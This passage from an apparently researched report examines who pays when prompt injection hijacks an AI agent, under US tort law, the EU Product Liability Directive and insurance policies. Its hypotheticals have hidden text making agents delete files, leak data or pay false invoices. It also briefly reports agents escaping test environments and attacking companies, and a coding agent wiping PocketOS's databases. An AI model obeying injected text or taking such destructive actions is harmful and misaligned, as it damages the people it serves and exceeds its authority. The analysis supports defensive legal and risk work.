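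The vendor's calculation differs from the deployer's because one precaution can protect many customers. If 100 customers each face an expected loss of $50,000 a year, a built-in approval system that prevents half of it saves $2.5 million a year. That would justify a far more expensive precaution than any one deployer could reasonably buy. It would also justify a cheaper precaution that the vendor had left for each customer to build.

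### Foreseeability and the attacker's act

A negligent defendant is generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce or which steps an agent will take. Some scholars answer that the general kind of failure is foreseeable even if the particular one isn't. Yao accepts that this general foreseeability may establish a duty of care but doubts that it can be used to divide fault between the user and the developer.

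Claimants should find it easy to prove that prompt injection in general was foreseeable, because vendors publish attack success rates, pay researchers for working attacks and warn customers about hidden instructions. The parties are more likely to argue over a particular precaution and who should have taken it.

The vendor can also blame the attacker. American courts sometimes treat a criminal's deliberate act as a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier careless party of liability. This defence usually fails when the crime is the danger that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door's lock broken cannot escape liability merely because a burglar chose to enter.

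The Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to stolen data in *Dittman v. UPMC* in 2018. Thieves had taken the personal details of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used some of them to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data and that the criminals' involvement did not remove that duty. Safeguards against injection are meant to stop attackers, so a vendor that left out a reasonable one would struggle to put all the blame on the attacker.

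Under California's AB 316, nobody who built, altered or used an AI system can defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law would not stop a vendor in an injection case from blaming the human attacker instead.

Yao wants courts to use the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence and look for the point at which the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log could show whether he had approved such a payment. Nobody had hijacked that agent, but in a case of prompt injection the log could show that an agent changed course just after reading a stranger's text. It might also show that the deployer had let strangers' text reach an agent with access to the deployer's most sensitive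 files, which would help the vendor.

### Purely financial losses in American law

A victim who proves carelessness can still lose because of the kind of damage. Most American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. This economic loss rule leaves businesses to divide such risks by contract and prevents one mistake from creating unlimited claims. It is a serious obstacle for victims of prompt injection because a leaked price list, for example, injures nobody and leaves the original file intact.

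Courts disagree about how the rule applies to stolen data. In *Dittman*, the employees could sue for financial losses because the employer's duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. The wholesaler would find it harder to use this argument against its vendor because their contract deals with the risk. The wholesaler's customers have no contract with the vendor, but they would have to persuade a court that the vendor owed a duty to people it had never dealt with.

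### Who can claim under the Directive

European product liability law bases liability on a defect in the product rather than the manufacturer's carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays by subscription. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

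A company that sells an agent under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. If the wholesaler offered shoppers a branded ordering agent built on another company's model, an injured shopper could claim against the wholesaler. If a defect in the model had made the agent defective, the shopper could claim the full amount from either the wholesaler or the model's developer, and the two companies would settle their shares between themselves.

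The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Someone who downloads OpenClaw from a public repository may therefore have no claim against its developers. A company that builds OpenClaw into a commercial product is also liable for defects in the open-source part. A free product can still be commercial, so the Directive can cover a free version of a vendor's agent.

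Only human beings can suffer compensable damage under the Directive, though an insurer that has paid a victim may be able to take over the victim's claim. The law covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property, because damage to a laptop used for both family and business is covered but the loss of a file used for both is not. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears, which matters because a consumer's lost files may cost only a few hundred euros to restore.

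In the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the European Union distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data. Purely financial loss or invasion of privacy is not enough on its own for a claim under the Directive. Victims may have rights under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but they cannot use the Directive to avoid proving what those laws require.

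Most of the injection losses and attacks described so far would therefore fall outside the Directive. EchoLeak exposed companies' documents, the Cline compromise mainly took up developers' working time, and the theft from Grok's wallet took money. ActuIA likewise concludes that the Directive will not require the seller of an agent to repay lost money. The attacks most likely to be covered are those that delete personal files or damage property, for instance by making a home assistant turn off a freezer.

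### Which agents the new law covers

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, while the old law covered products released before that date, so neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Agents already on the market stay under the old law unless their manufacturer substantially modifies them, for example through an update. A substantially modified agent counts as newly released at the time of the change, so the new law applies. Unless specific safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk. Letting an email agent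 delete files for the first time might qualify, while a routine security update probably would not. Whether a new model would qualify depends on what it could do and what the vendor had planned for.

### Attackers, updates and evidence

Several of the Directive's rules help the victim of a hijack. Under Article 13, a manufacturer is no less liable because a third party's act contributed to the damage, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The vendor of a defective agent therefore cannot pay less by blaming the attacker. A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by failing to install an update.

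A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A vendor can change a hosted agent at any time, so it can still be liable when someone finds a new way to attack it years after launch. The Directive does not create a separate duty to issue updates, but a vendor that fails to issue a necessary one can be liable for the damage.

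The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include what the agent read before it acted. If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules would help the claimant after an attack like ShadowLeak, which leaves most of the evidence with the vendor.

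A court can also presume that a product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under Article 15, a contract cannot exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. OpenAI's clause on responsibility for agents and its cap on damages would therefore not defeat a valid claim under the Directive. They would still matter to claims by a company, or by a consumer who had lost only money.

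### Is an agent defective if nobody can remove the weakness?

All of this helps the victim only if the agent is defective or the court presumes it is. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a court doesn't apply an expert's lower expectations or one customer's higher ones. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements.

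Some decisions under the 1985 law, which had a similar test, support the victim. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a mineral water bottle that had exploded and injured a child. The manufacturer argued that no inspection could reliably find every tiny crack, but the court held that consumers were still entitled to expect a bottle that would not explode. In 2001 an English judge ruled similarly for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. For part of the period when they were infected, donated blood could not be screened for the virus, but the public expected clean blood and had not accepted the risk.

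Vendors can cite a 2016 decision in which another English judge disagreed with the reasoning in the blood case and held that whether a manufacturer could have avoided a risk may be relevant. The exploding bottle case also differs because the bottle was a faulty example of a generally safe design, whereas every copy of an agent has the same weakness. For design faults, the German court asked in a 2009 case about airbags whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable when the product was released. Under that approach, a vendor could argue that no model is immune to injection.

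But the product is the whole agent, and a vendor can make an agent safer without fixing the model. The vendor can keep deleted files in a recoverable folder for 30 days, or require a confirmation that the model cannot skip. A court could accept that every model is vulnerable to prompt injection and still find an agent defective because it permanently deleted a user's files in response to a stranger's text.

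The vendor could also raise the state-of-knowledge defence in Article 11. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was on the market and under its control. The defence does not cover a known defect merely because nobody could fix it. In the bottle case, the German court refused to apply the equivalent defence to a known danger that the manufacturer could not eliminate. Vendors publicly acknowledge prompt injection, so the defence should not cover the general weakness.

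A vendor might do better by defining the defect narrowly, conceding that injections were known but arguing that nobody could have discovered a particular chain of steps, such as the one in EchoLeak. If the court instead saw the defect as giving an easily misled model the power to delete files, the attacker's exact wording would not matter. Even if the court accepted the narrow definition, the defence would weaken if the vendor still controlled the agent after a researcher had reported the chain.

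Patients in the blood case did not know about the risk, whereas vendors such as OpenAI warn their users about prompt injection. The wording around a product affects how much safety people can expect, but under the directive's recitals, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A long help page telling consumers to keep the agent away from anything valuable would therefore be weak protection for a vendor that advertises the agent for tasks involving valuable things.

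Restricted permissions give the vendor a better argument, because they change what the product does. A vendor that blocks permanent deletion by default, checks destructive actions outside the model and lets users reverse mistakes can argue that it provided reasonable safety even though one attack succeeded. A confirmation button helps the vendor less if people predictably click it without reading. Under the recitals, a machine operator's lapse of concentration is foreseeable behaviour, and a court could treat approval fatigue the same way. A consumer who deliberately turned off a clear and useful safeguard might still receive less compensation.

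Treating every successful injection as proof of a defect would also make vendors liable for harm from injections in any file an agent could reach, and some would withdraw useful agents from Europe. The Directive does not go that far, since the claimant has to prove that the product was not safe enough, and the existence of a safer product does not prove this by itself. The more persuasive reading is that an agent is defective when its design lets a foreseeable injection cause serious harm that reasonable restrictions would have prevented. Courts have not yet tested this reading, and claimants could cite the bottle case to argue that even the best available safeguards are insufficient.

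According to the recitals, a court should be able to find a product defective without examining it for a fault if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That idea came from physical products, but it could fit agents even better because copies of the same version are identical. After one successful claim, a vendor might face claims from everyone whose files that version had destroyed.

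### Destroyed photographs and a leaked price list

Suppose a consumer in Hungary subscribes to an agent released in January 2027 and asks it to tidy a folder of downloads. Hidden text in a downloaded recipe makes the agent delete the family's photos. A recovery company charges €1,200 and restores half of them.

The consumer can claim the €1,200 if the agent was defective. National law determines whether they can also receive compensation for the sentimental value of the lost photographs. If a free backup had contained all of them, there might be no material loss. The claim would exclude any photographs the consumer used for work, such as pictures for a freelance design business.

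The same questions about damage and defect would arise if the agent deleted the photographs by mistake, with no attacker. The consumer might find the defect easier to prove in that case, because a court can presume one after an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. In the hijack, the vendor could dispute that the malfunction was obvious, and the consumer would probably need the agent's logs.

Few people would go to court alone over €1,200. The Directive allows existing collective actions, in which a consumer organisation could bring many small claims together. Such an action could make the vendor pay for losses like those in the Cline example, where no individual lost enough to sue, provided the Directive covers losses of that kind.

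If the wholesaler's agent sends its price list to a competitor and the wholesaler loses €200,000 in sales, the wholesaler cannot claim under the Directive.

| Question | Consumer's photographs | Wholesaler's price list |
|---|---|---|
| Can the victim claim under the Directive? | Yes | No, because it is a company |
| Is the loss of a covered kind? | Yes, if the files were not used for work | No, because the data leaked and was commercial |
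| Can the vendor blame the attacker? | Not to reduce its liability for a defect | Possibly, under other law |
| Does the contract's damages cap apply? | No | Usually |
| What is the main obstacle? | Proving the defect | Finding a broken promise or a duty that covers financial loss |

The wholesaler has to rely on its contract or on national law outside the Directive. If the leaked file contains personal data about the wholesaler's customers, they may be able to claim compensation from it under the GDPR. The wholesaler would then face those claims as well as its own lost sales, and would have only a capped claim against the vendor.

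### National laws and the missing directive

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the 9 December deadline, reported that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished transposing the directive. Another twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress.

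Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, later passed the law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria published a draft, but on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had still not put a bill before parliament.

If a country has missed the deadline for adopting the Directive into national law, a consumer there cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an old statute may leave them little room to do so, particularly on whether software is a product. The consumer might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline, but recovering €1,200 that way would be slow.

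The defences will also vary by country. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the state-of-knowledge defence, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products. Reed Smith found that Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language for the presumptions that help claimants with complex technology. Those differences may not survive a legal challenge, because the Directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

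The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have dealt with some of the claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, for companies as well as consumers. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. National law would still have decided which financial losses claimants could recover.

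The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

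The Product Liability Directive already treats phone chargers and AI software alike, which makes the charger an awkward example. The directive does not give a company a claim for leaked secrets, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never released the product. Van Sparrentak wants new rules to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed debate to recent incidents with agents, including harm during tests before a commercial release.

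### No known lawsuits over injection losses

As of early December 2026, no publicly known lawsuit seeks to hold an agent's vendor liable for a loss caused by prompt injection. The new Directive is too recent to have produced any. Plaintiffs could already sue under American law, but the cases that Yao analyses concern failures that don't depend on an outsider hijacking the AI: the Davos sponsorship, invented legal citations in a court filing, a companion chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user, and an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer.

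Losses may have occurred even though there have been no lawsuits. Victims may not know why money or data disappeared, and many known losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Arbitration and private settlements can also keep business disputes out of public records. Until a court rules on a claim for such losses, vendors and their customers have to estimate their exposure from contracts and from court decisions in cases involving bottles, blood and stolen employee records.

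## Insurance exclusions and policies that do not mention AI

A business that cannot recover much from its agent's vendor may still be able to claim on its own insurance. But many policies do not mention AI, so it is unclear whether they cover a loss caused by a hijacked agent. Insurers call this silent cover. It means the customer cannot count on a payment, and the insurer may owe one for a risk it never priced. In 2025 and 2026 insurers began to address AI explicitly in their policies, with liability insurers mostly drafting exclusions and cyber insurers mostly confirming cover.

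### Silent cyber

Insurers have had this problem before, with cyberattacks. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on property policies that covered every risk they did not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts, which did not mention cyberattacks. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

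Insurers call unplanned exposure to cyber losses "silent cyber". According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Lloyd's insurance market in London responded by requiring property insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. American liability insurers had already added exclusions for data breaches, and businesses could buy separate cyber policies to fill the gap.

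AI's role in a loss may be hard to isolate. Leung and colleagues point out that AI can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed, or part of the background. When an employee uses a chatbot to draft a contract that later leads to a lawsuit, it's debatable whether AI had anything to do with the loss.

### Verisk's general liability exclusions

Most American general liability policies are based on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies cover a business against claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. In January 2026 ISO introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion for policies other than general liability.

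| Exclusion | Policies affected | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
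| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional errors, and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of anyone's use of AI |

According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that writes emails and commands fits that definition.

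The exclusion is broad largely because of the phrase "arising out of", which many American courts read as requiring only some causal connection. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

Suppose hidden text in an email makes the wholesaler's agent tell a customer that a shelf can hold 200 kilograms when the real limit is 20. The shelf collapses and injures someone. General liability insurance would normally cover the claim, but the CG 40 47 exclusion would probably remove that coverage. The result would be the same if the agent had simply misread the catalogue, because the exclusion's wording does not distinguish a hijack from a mistake.

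### W. R. Berkley's exclusion

*The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, in the National Law Review, reproduces Berkley's exclusion, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". The user can be any person or entity, so the exclusion might apply even if the only AI involved was the chatbot an attacker used to write a phishing email. It also lists inadequate AI training or procedures, and products that incorporate AI. Several of these provisions would apply if a customer sued the wholesaler's directors for failing to control its agent.

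Berkley defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, which arguably covers an ordinary spam filter. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), presented to a forum of Lloyd's insurers in April 2026, includes almost identical wording, so the language is circulating beyond Berkley's own policies.

### How many policies contain an exclusion

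Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, searched American insurers' filings with state regulators up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. Almost all concerned policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

The count covers filed forms, so it doesn't show how many policies include an exclusion or how often Berkley attaches its own. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records, even if it never attaches the form to a policy. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, makes the same point in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*: "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." The count also omits insurers that do not have to file their forms.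 A lawyer quoted in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, expected actual use to remain unknown at least until policies came up for renewal.

### One hijack under four policies

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can also pay invoices. Hidden text in an email makes it send a stranger the customer file, which contains names, contact details and prices, and then pay a false invoice for $60,000. The wholesaler spends $50,000 investigating the leak and notifying customers, who claim $90,000 from the wholesaler. The total is $200,000.

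| Policy | What it might pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler's cyber policy | $140,000 for the investigation, notices and customers' claims | Whether anyone gained unauthorised access |
| Vendor's technology errors policy | Whatever the vendor owes the wholesaler | The damages cap in the vendor's contract |
| Wholesaler's crime policy | The $60,000 payment | Who gave the payment instruction |
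| Wholesaler's general liability policy | Probably nothing | No injury or physical damage |

Technology errors and omissions insurance covers companies that sell technology when a customer blames their product for a loss. A furniture wholesaler would rarely buy it, but the vendor of its AI agent probably would. Apart from the vendor's legal costs, the policy pays only what the vendor legally owes, so if the contract limits damages to the $6,000 the wholesaler paid in the past year, the insurer owes no more than that.

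Crime insurance covers stolen money, but policies are often written on the assumption that a criminal will deceive an employee or impersonate the business to its bank. In this case, the criminal deceived the wholesaler's AI agent, which sent the bank a genuine instruction. Gangcuangco, in *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement*, describes wording from the insurer Coalition that extends cover for fraudulent transfers to requests made with deepfakes or other AI. That extension helps when AI is used to deceive a person, but it may not cover the wholesaler's loss.

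The general liability policy would probably pay nothing even without CG 40 47, because stolen money is not property damage and standard forms exclude most claims over leaked data. The new exclusion therefore matters mainly for the minority of injections that cause physical harm. The number of general liability exclusions is a poor guide to whether insurance covers the data thefts and false payments that injection usually causes.

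### Does an injection count as unauthorised access?

Cyber policies typically pay for a security failure, which they define partly as unauthorised access to the customer's computer system. The attacker only sent an email to a public address, and the wholesaler's agent logged in with its own valid credentials and opened files it had permission to open.

In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), New York's highest court considered a similar argument about computer fraud cover. A health insurer had lost more than $18 million to false claims, many of which medical providers had entered directly into its system. Its policy covered a "fraudulent entry" of data, which the court held meant entry by a hacker, not false information from people with permission to use the system. An insurer could argue that a stranger who injects a prompt likewise used an open channel to submit misleading text.

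The wholesaler would prefer *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018). Thieves sent a company emails containing code that made its email system display a colleague's name and picture, and employees transferred $4.8 million. A federal appeals court held that the computer fraud cover applied because the code had manipulated the email system. Hidden instructions resemble that code more than a false medical bill, since they change what the software does. But the insurer could answer that the agent processed the instructions as it processes any other text.

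The Perplexity ruling treated an agent as its user's tool, which could help either the wholesaler or the insurer. The wholesaler can argue that the attacker was the user, and the insurer can argue that the wholesaler was. But the case was about an anti-hacking statute, and a court reading an insurance policy would start from the policy's definitions. Where the wording is ambiguous, American courts generally favour the policyholder.

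Some policies may cover unauthorised *use* of a system as well as unauthorised access, and "use" describes a hijack better. Many also cover the unauthorised disclosure of personal or confidential data, however it happened. Under that cover, the wholesaler could recover the cost of the leaked customer file without proving that anyone broke in. It would still have to prove a security failure to recover other losses, such as the cost of restoring files that a hijacked agent had deleted.

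Leung and colleagues expect cyber insurance to remain the main source of payment for injection losses. Cyber insurers have covered new kinds of attack before, including ransomware and fraud through hacked business email accounts, and the consequences of an injection often resemble those of ordinary data theft.

### PocketOS: a deletion without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the backups were lost too and that the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had a valid access token with more permissions than it needed, and nobody had attacked the company.

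A policy that pays only for a security failure might not cover PocketOS's loss, because there was no intruder. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, often with a lower limit, and a company in PocketOS's position would need that extension. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla sells AI-specific policies, told Reuters that the harder cases have "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Both parts of that description fit PocketOS. The victim of a prompt injection has a better argument for cover because there was an attacker, even if no credentials were used without authorization.

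The victim first has to show that an injection occurred, because a policyholder normally has to prove that a loss falls within the cover. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Without a record of what the agent read, a hijack may look just like the PocketOS incident, so a deployer that wants to rely on its cyber policy has a financial reason to keep such records.

### Cyber wording in August and September 2026

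*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, August 2026), a Reuters story, reported that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their policies shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies. Cyber insurers were mostly explaining how their existing wording applied to AI rather than adding exclusions.

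Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI learns to find weaknesses and attack by itself. Beazley said customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. Serene Davis of QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses remain covered. This suggests that losses from an AI-written virus would be covered, but it does not resolve the wholesaler's problem, because the dispute would be over whether its agent's email was a conventional cyber incident.

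Some executives described narrower exclusions under discussion. One would apply when a single AI model or platform causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers might treat as outside cyber insurance. The second exclusion could also apply to a hijacked agent if an insurer argued that the agent was designed to follow the text it reads.

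Beazley confirmed its AI cover on 17 September. Its head of cyber risks, Alessandro Lezzi, said in Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) that the wording protects clients "in the event of a cyber attack, AI-driven or otherwise". Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, noted that this addresses the attacker's AI but leaves questions about the client's own. A person can hijack a client's agent without using AI, so the client's AI may be the only AI involved in an attack.

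Eight days later, Beazley announced two additions to its cyber cover for clients' own AI. One covers regulatory investigations and fines after unintentional misuse. The other, according to the *Markets/Coverages* column of 25 September, protects a company that suspends its malfunctioning AI before serious harm occurs. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes the losses as business interruption and lost earnings. Cover for these losses could remove one reason to leave a suspect agent running, if "malfunctioning" includes an agent with a newly discovered injection flaw.

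Other insurers have done more than confirm that they cover attacks. CFC (2026) announced in June that it was adding explicit AI wording to seven kinds of policy, including cyber and technology errors, to address problems such as invented answers.

Insurance that expressly covers AI can still pay less than a customer expects. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim because of a sublimit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. Assured (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says insurers such as QBE and Beazley had introduced sublimits for unauthorised use of a company's AI systems and for fines for AI misuse. An insurer might try to apply the sublimit for unauthorised use to a hijacked agent, so the wholesaler would want to know whether that sublimit applies only to stolen computing time or also to what an attacker makes the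 agent do.

### The Leung study

Leung and colleagues tried to map this market as it stood in May 2026. They listed 55 AI-related threats, drawn largely from published security catalogues, and 26 insurance items. Fourteen were products or additions that expressly cover AI, six were existing kinds of policy such as cyber and crime, and six were exclusions or expected exclusions. They assigned one of four codes to each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and item.

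| Code | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material expressly covers the threat | 243 (17.0%) |
| Silent | Neither covered nor excluded, so a claim depends on disputed wording | 127 (8.9%) |
| Excluded | The wording expressly removes the threat | 91 (6.4%) |
| No position | Irrelevant, or too little public evidence | 969 (67.8%) |

The coding rules for doubtful cases were generous to insurers' marketing. Coders marked a threat as affirmative, without seeing the contract, if a product page named it or used a general phrase, such as "AI agent failure", that plausibly included it. They applied an exclusion to whatever its published wording would capture, and coded a claim as silent if it rested on a single press report. Three people coded each combination independently, using AI models to help find sources and check consistency. They discussed disagreements and chose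 the more cautious code if they still could not agree.

Of the 461 combinations with any position, 52.7% were affirmative. Leung and colleagues call this an upper bound because they coded insurers' public statements, not signed policies or paid claims. A product that advertises cover for agent failures may contain conditions that defeat most claims. The exclusion figures, by contrast, may be too low. Berkley's exclusion removed 39 of the 55 threats. The coders counted only three for Verisk's forms, but they warn that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

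No product in the study expressly covers or excludes the lethal trifecta itself. The coders marked AI-specific products and standard cyber and technology errors and omissions policies as silent on it, and found no position for many others.

A policy can cover or exclude theft by prompt injection without mentioning the trifecta. Insurers usually cover or exclude events, whereas the trifecta is a way of setting up an agent, and the study lists prompt injection as a separate threat. Berkley's wording, for example, would exclude a claim over a hijacked agent because the claim plainly arises out of the use of AI. The finding still suggests that insurers were not yet pricing the setup that makes data theft possible.

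Insurers' attention also doesn't match the record of actual harm. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, though none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat.

### Can insurers cover injection?

Leung and colleagues use six criteria to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk, condensed from a list Baruch Berliner published in 1982. They scored the trifecta on each criterion, and the last column shows how the criteria apply to injection losses more generally.

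| Criterion | Score for the trifecta | Applied to injection |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is accidental | Partly met | The attack is outside the deployer's control, but the agent's permissions are not |
| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and size | Partly met | Tests measure how often attempts work, not how many criminals try or what they take |
| Losses are independent | Met | Doubtful where customers share a model |
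| The largest loss has a limit | Met | A policy limit caps each claim, but not the number of claims |
| Customers can afford the premium | Partly met | Depends heavily on what the agent can do |
| The customer does not cause or invite the loss | Partly met | An insured deployer has less reason to restrict its agent |

Leung and colleagues' independence score looks too favourable for prompt injection. They score the risk from shared models separately, and fail it on independence, limited losses and affordable premiums. But companies that use the same model are exposed to the same injections, so an insurer cannot price the two risks separately.

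### Losses that depend on permissions

An insurer that can't tell which customers restrict their agents can face adverse selection. In the wholesaler's earlier comparison, the expected loss was $120,000 a year with full permissions and $3,000 if the agent could not send anything out. If an insurer had equal numbers of both kinds of customer, it would have to charge each at least $61,500 a year to cover its claims. The customers with restricted agents would refuse to pay that to cover an expected loss of $3,000, and once they left, the premium would have to rise to $120,000.

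The insurer could ask about permissions, but ordinary cyber questionnaires were not designed for that. Kenneally examined 357 public AI incidents and found that in 329 of them (92%) no standard cyber precaution, such as patching or stronger logins, would have helped. Her sample includes many harms unrelated to injection, such as biased decisions, so that percentage does not apply to hijacks specifically. Still, a strong login cannot show whether the user wanted an agent's next action. Hopkins suggested that insurers ask who checks an AI system's output, what training its users receive and how the system resists cyberattacks. None of his questions directly covers whose text an agent reads or what it can do without approval.

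Even a truthful answer can go out of date. An employee can turn off confirmations, or a vendor can release an update that lets the agent do more. The insurer could then dispute the wholesaler's claim because the application described a safer agent. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer had wrongly said it used multi-factor authentication throughout. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

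Leung and colleagues conclude that a deployer should remove one part of the trifecta before looking for insurance, and that insurers should make cover conditional on how the agent is set up. Some AI-specific policies already depend on an audit of the agent.

### One model, thousands of claims

Shared flaws are a problem even if every deployer answers honestly, because the insurer must hold enough capital to pay all the resulting claims at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% annual chance of a hijack that costs $200,000. The expected loss is $2 million a year, and if the hijacks are independent, $4.2 million would cover the year's claims in at least 999 years out of 1,000.

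If all 10,000 customers share one flaw, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer would need $2 billion in the year an attacker exploited it. If keeping that much capital available costs 8% a year, the insurer would spend $160 million a year, or $16,000 per customer, to cover an expected loss of $200 each. Few customers would pay that much, so the insurer would probably cap its payments for a single event or exclude events that affect many customers at once. Some insurers already exclude them, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The article also cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

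Insurers manage hurricane risk partly by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a storm reaches a specified measure, such as wind speed. Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no accepted equivalent. An outage or the withdrawal of a model could trigger a bond, but may not track customers' losses. Prompt injection would be an even worse trigger, because a theft can remain hidden for months. Leung and colleagues also consider insurance pools and a government guarantee, but expect simpler measures first, such as special limits on losses from a shared provider. Customers could also use models from different vendors, although attacks often transfer between them.

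### The dispute over exclusions

Insurers have substantial reasons to exclude AI, because they have little claims history and a single fault can repeat very quickly. Alan Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a camera system that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Kenneally accepts that an exclusion can be rational, but says that businesses often lose cover without realising it.

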